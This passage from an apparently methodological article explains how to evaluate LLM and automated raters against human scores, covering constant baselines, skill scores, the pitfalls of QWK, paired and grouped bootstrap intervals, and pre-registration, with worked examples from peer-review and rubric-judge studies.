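Noisy human scores don't seem to explain GPT-4's poor result. Across the 890 results in the meta-analysis, how well humans agreed with each other on a question had no detectable relationship with how well language models agreed with humans. There were only ten questions, though, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

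Peer review gives a clearer comparison between models and a single person. In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) took 200 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024. They compared a predictor trained on earlier papers' titles and abstracts with an LLM reviewer developed by Sakana AI. For the human reference, they compared the score from one randomly chosen review of each paper with the average score from that paper's other reviews.

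| Predictor | Pearson's r with human scores | Largest possible cut in RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | 0.412 | 9% |
| Trained predictor | 0.330 | 6% |
| Sakana's LLM reviewer | 0.161 | 1% |

The last column applies the error formula to each correlation. Even a reviewer's score, ideally rescaled, would be only slightly closer to the other reviewers' average than a constant would be.

The human correlation of 0.412 is far below the highest achievable value. If each paper had three other reviews and all reviews were equally noisy, this correlation would imply a reliability of about 0.30 for a single review. A perfect judge's scores would then have a correlation of about 0.75 with the average of the other three.

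The ranking of the three predictors is also less certain than it looks. Hoepner and colleagues report ±0.044 for the human reviewers and ±0.030 for the trained predictor, but these ranges come from repeating the random choice of reviewer and retraining the predictor. They don't include the uncertainty from having only 200 papers. With 200 papers, the usual 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.29 to 0.52 for the human reviewers, 0.20 to 0.45 for the trained predictor and 0.02 to 0.29 for the LLM. Across all ICLR papers in their data, the human correlation was 0.504.

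### What QWK adds and where it misleads

QWK is useful because it exposes the weakness of constant predictions that have high accuracy. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) points out that giving every essay the mean or most frequent score can produce an accuracy of 60% or more, but always gives a kappa of 0. QWK also responds to differences in the average and spread of two raters' scores, which correlations ignore, so it is a reasonable summary of how interchangeable the scores are.

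QWK and the concordance correlation coefficient share a formula, so they are equal if both use variances and covariances that divide by n. Uto treats the coefficient as an approximation to QWK and finds an average difference of 0.005 in simulations, which presumably comes from rounding or from dividing by n − 1. On the ten essays, dividing by n − 1 changes the coefficient only from 0.3137 to 0.3143.

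QWK can mislead readers who treat it as a measure of accuracy. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) uses the conventional labels, in which 0.2 to 0.4 is "fair" agreement, 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". By these labels, the LLM's agreement with the teacher is fair, even though its RMSE is a third higher than that of always predicting the mean.

A rater can show substantial agreement and still do worse than predicting the mean. The unbiased rater from the discussion of range restriction made equally large errors on both sets of tweets. It did worse than the mean on the original tweets, where its QWK would be 0.61, and much better than the mean on the balanced sample, where its QWK would be 0.86.

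To find how high QWK must be to guarantee a lower squared error than the mean of the test labels, let A = 2rk and B = k² + b², where r is the correlation, k the spread ratio and b the standardised bias from the error formula. The skill score for squared error is A − B, and QWK is A / (1 + B).

Any rater with a QWK above 0.8 beats the mean. A rater that doesn't beat the mean has B ≥ A. Because r can't exceed 1, k is at least A/2, so B is also at least A²/4. Under these two constraints, QWK is highest when A and B both equal 4, which gives 4/5. A rater with a QWK of exactly 0.8 may only tie with the mean, which happens if its scores are perfectly correlated with the labels and have the same average but twice the standard deviation.

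*Beyond Holistic Scores* notes that QWK also depends on how the scale is defined, and that its quadratic penalty may not match how serious the mistakes are for teachers. It therefore reports Kendall's tau and a classification measure beside QWK. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) adds the standardised difference between the average predicted and human scores, which helps readers see whether bias is lowering QWK. Neither set of measures shows whether the rater beats a constant, so a report still needs a skill score.

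### Paired intervals

The rater and the constant predict the same labels, so their errors are usually related. A paired bootstrap takes this into account:

1. For each item, subtract the constant's squared error from the rater's.
2. Draw as many items as there are in the test set, with replacement, and average their differences.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times and report the range of the middle 95% of averages.

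For MAE, the first step uses absolute errors. To get an interval for the skill score, recalculate the whole score in each sample.

Pairing narrows the interval for the recalibrated LLM, whose predictions are close to the mean and so tend to have large errors on the same essays. Treating the two sets of errors as unrelated would make the interval about two and a half times as wide. For the raw scores, pairing makes the interval slightly wider, because the LLM does well on the two essays where the mean is furthest off.

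Resampling should keep related items together. If a test has 50 essays on each of four prompts, the bootstrap should draw whole prompts, although four are too few for a trustworthy interval. Ignoring groups can make results look far too certain. If each group has m items and the error differences within a group have a correlation of c, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)c times what it would be for unrelated items. With 20 essays per prompt and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times as large, so the interval should be about 1.7 times as wide.

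These intervals are computed with the fitted constant and recalibration line held fixed. If the training set is small, the bootstrap should also resample the training set and refit the constant and the line each time.

*The out-of-sample R²* derives a standard error for the skill score for squared error. Write MST for the mean's squared error on new items and q for MSE/MST. Then

SE² ≈ [var(MSE) − 2q · cov(MSE, MST) + q² · var(MST)] / MST²

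The variances and covariance in this formula describe how the two errors would vary from one data set to another. The covariance matters because both errors depend on the same labels. The paper estimates it by bootstrapping, or by leaving out one item at a time. Dividing the skill score by its standard error tests whether the model really beats the mean.

The paper's plant data show how wide the intervals can be. With 62 rapeseed plants, a model based on gene activity had a skill score of 0.42 for the number of seeds (95% interval 0.03 to 0.82) and 0.11 for the number of branches (95% interval −0.22 to 0.44). Many LLM evaluations have about as many items and much weaker predictions.

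The paper also found a problem with cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests on each part after fitting on the rest. Averaging the skill scores from each part gave results that were too low, sometimes dramatically. It is better to combine the squared errors from all the parts and calculate one skill score from them.

### Choosing the metric in advance

For the ten essays, a developer could truthfully report fair agreement, a positive correlation with the teacher, or an 80% chance of being within one grade. Readers would not learn from any of these that a constant prediction has smaller errors than the model.

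Testing several metrics also makes a false positive more likely. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 23%. Metrics calculated from the same scores aren't independent, so the real figure is lower, but it rises if a developer also chooses among constants, rounding rules and subsets of items.

The meta-analysis *Autoscoring Anticlimax* found signs of selective reporting in research on a public set of ten short-answer questions. Nearly every paper it excluded either didn't report QWK, the accepted metric for these data, or left out some of the questions. The meta-analysis concludes that researchers are hiding bad results. That is plausible, but the omissions don't show what the missing results were, and some researchers may have had other reasons to study only a few questions.

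The best protection against selective reporting is to write down the main metric, constant, recalibration method and groups of items before scoring the test set. Other metrics are still worth reporting, as long as readers know which one was chosen in advance.

### A recent comparison of rubric judges

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) follows much of this advice. It compares three LLMs from their developers' cheaper ranges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The study uses nine sets of items with human judgements, seven of them mainly ordinal.

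Rao and Callison-Burch's human reference compares each rater with the rounded average of the other raters. They note that this isn't an upper limit for the models, because that average uses one fewer rating than the labels the models are tested against. The human reference is available for six of the seven ordinal sets. For the seventh, HelpSteer2, the study uses one combined label per item rather than individual ratings, so it compares the models with a constant instead.

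On HelpSteer2, a set of AI assistants' replies, the constant predicts the most common level for each rated quality and is right 60.0% of the time. The three LLMs are right 39% to 55% of the time. Their QWKs are 0.29 to 0.34, against 0 for the constant, so their scores contain information about the replies. The Decider's better version reaches 63.1%, but its lead over the constant isn't statistically significant. This constant is an oracle, which makes it slightly harder to beat.

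A human reference can't replace a baseline that ignores the text. On a set of answers to everyday questions, every model agrees with the labels more often than the human reference does (65% to 72%, against 55%), which could make the models look superhuman. But a baseline that uses only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer is right 68% of the time, and no model is significantly better.

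The results on 258 ELLIPSE essays show why order and level need separate measures. One version of Jev agrees exactly with the label on 13.4% of grades, compared with 51.4% for the human reference. But its average rank correlation with the raters' mean is 0.481, almost the same as the 0.483 between the two raters. Adding one level to all its scores raises its exact agreement to 50.4%, although the researchers chose that correction using the same essays.

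A report of exact agreement should state how labels were rounded, because the rule can change the result. Nearly half of the ELLIPSE labels are averages that end in a half, such as 3.5, and the study rounds them up. Rounding them down would raise Jev's exact agreement from 13.4% to 29.1%. The problem doesn't arise for RMSE if scores are compared with the unrounded averages.

The study used a paired bootstrap with 10,000 samples. Of 27 accuracy differences between Jev and the LLMs, eight were statistically significant, but only four remained so after correction for multiple comparisons. When Rao and Callison-Burch resampled whole groups of related items in the four sets that have them, nine of 12 intervals became wider and four conclusions changed. Luna's lead over Jev on one set of 60 chatbot replies was no longer significant, because the replies came from only 12 conversations.

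They added the Decider later. About two and a half hours before it scored any test items, they recorded the claims they would check. They made some other choices after seeing results, including how small a difference counts as equal performance, and the paper identifies these.

### A checklist

- Before scoring the test set, choose the main error measure and the constant that suits it.
- Publish the number of labels at each level and the rule for rounding them.
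- Fit the constant and the recalibration to the same training labels.
- Give the error and skill score for both raw and recalibrated scores.
- Report a rank correlation, QWK and the errors per level.
- If items come in groups, add a group-mean baseline and resample whole groups.
- Compare the rater with a human, and estimate the reliability of the labels.
- Give a paired interval for the difference from the constant.

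### Releasing the predictions

The most useful addition to a report is a file with each item's label, group and scores, because researchers can't anticipate every comparison readers will want. Readers can use the file to add a missing constant baseline, try another metric or check a surprising result. It would also make the mismatch between RMSE and correlation in the LLM-Rubric study easy to resolve.

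Saved predictions also let researchers try new analyses without rerunning the models, even after a provider has withdrawn or changed one. Rao and Callison-Burch, for example, reused stored answers to test other rounding rules and combinations of models.

Privacy may prevent researchers from publishing pupils' essays or patients' drawings, but the file doesn't need to include them. If even individual scores are too sensitive, a cross-table like the one for the ten essays is a good substitute. Readers can use it to calculate every number given for the raw LLM, including the paired interval, because the constant's error depends only on the label. They can't use it to check whether two LLMs make mistakes on the same items or to resample by group.
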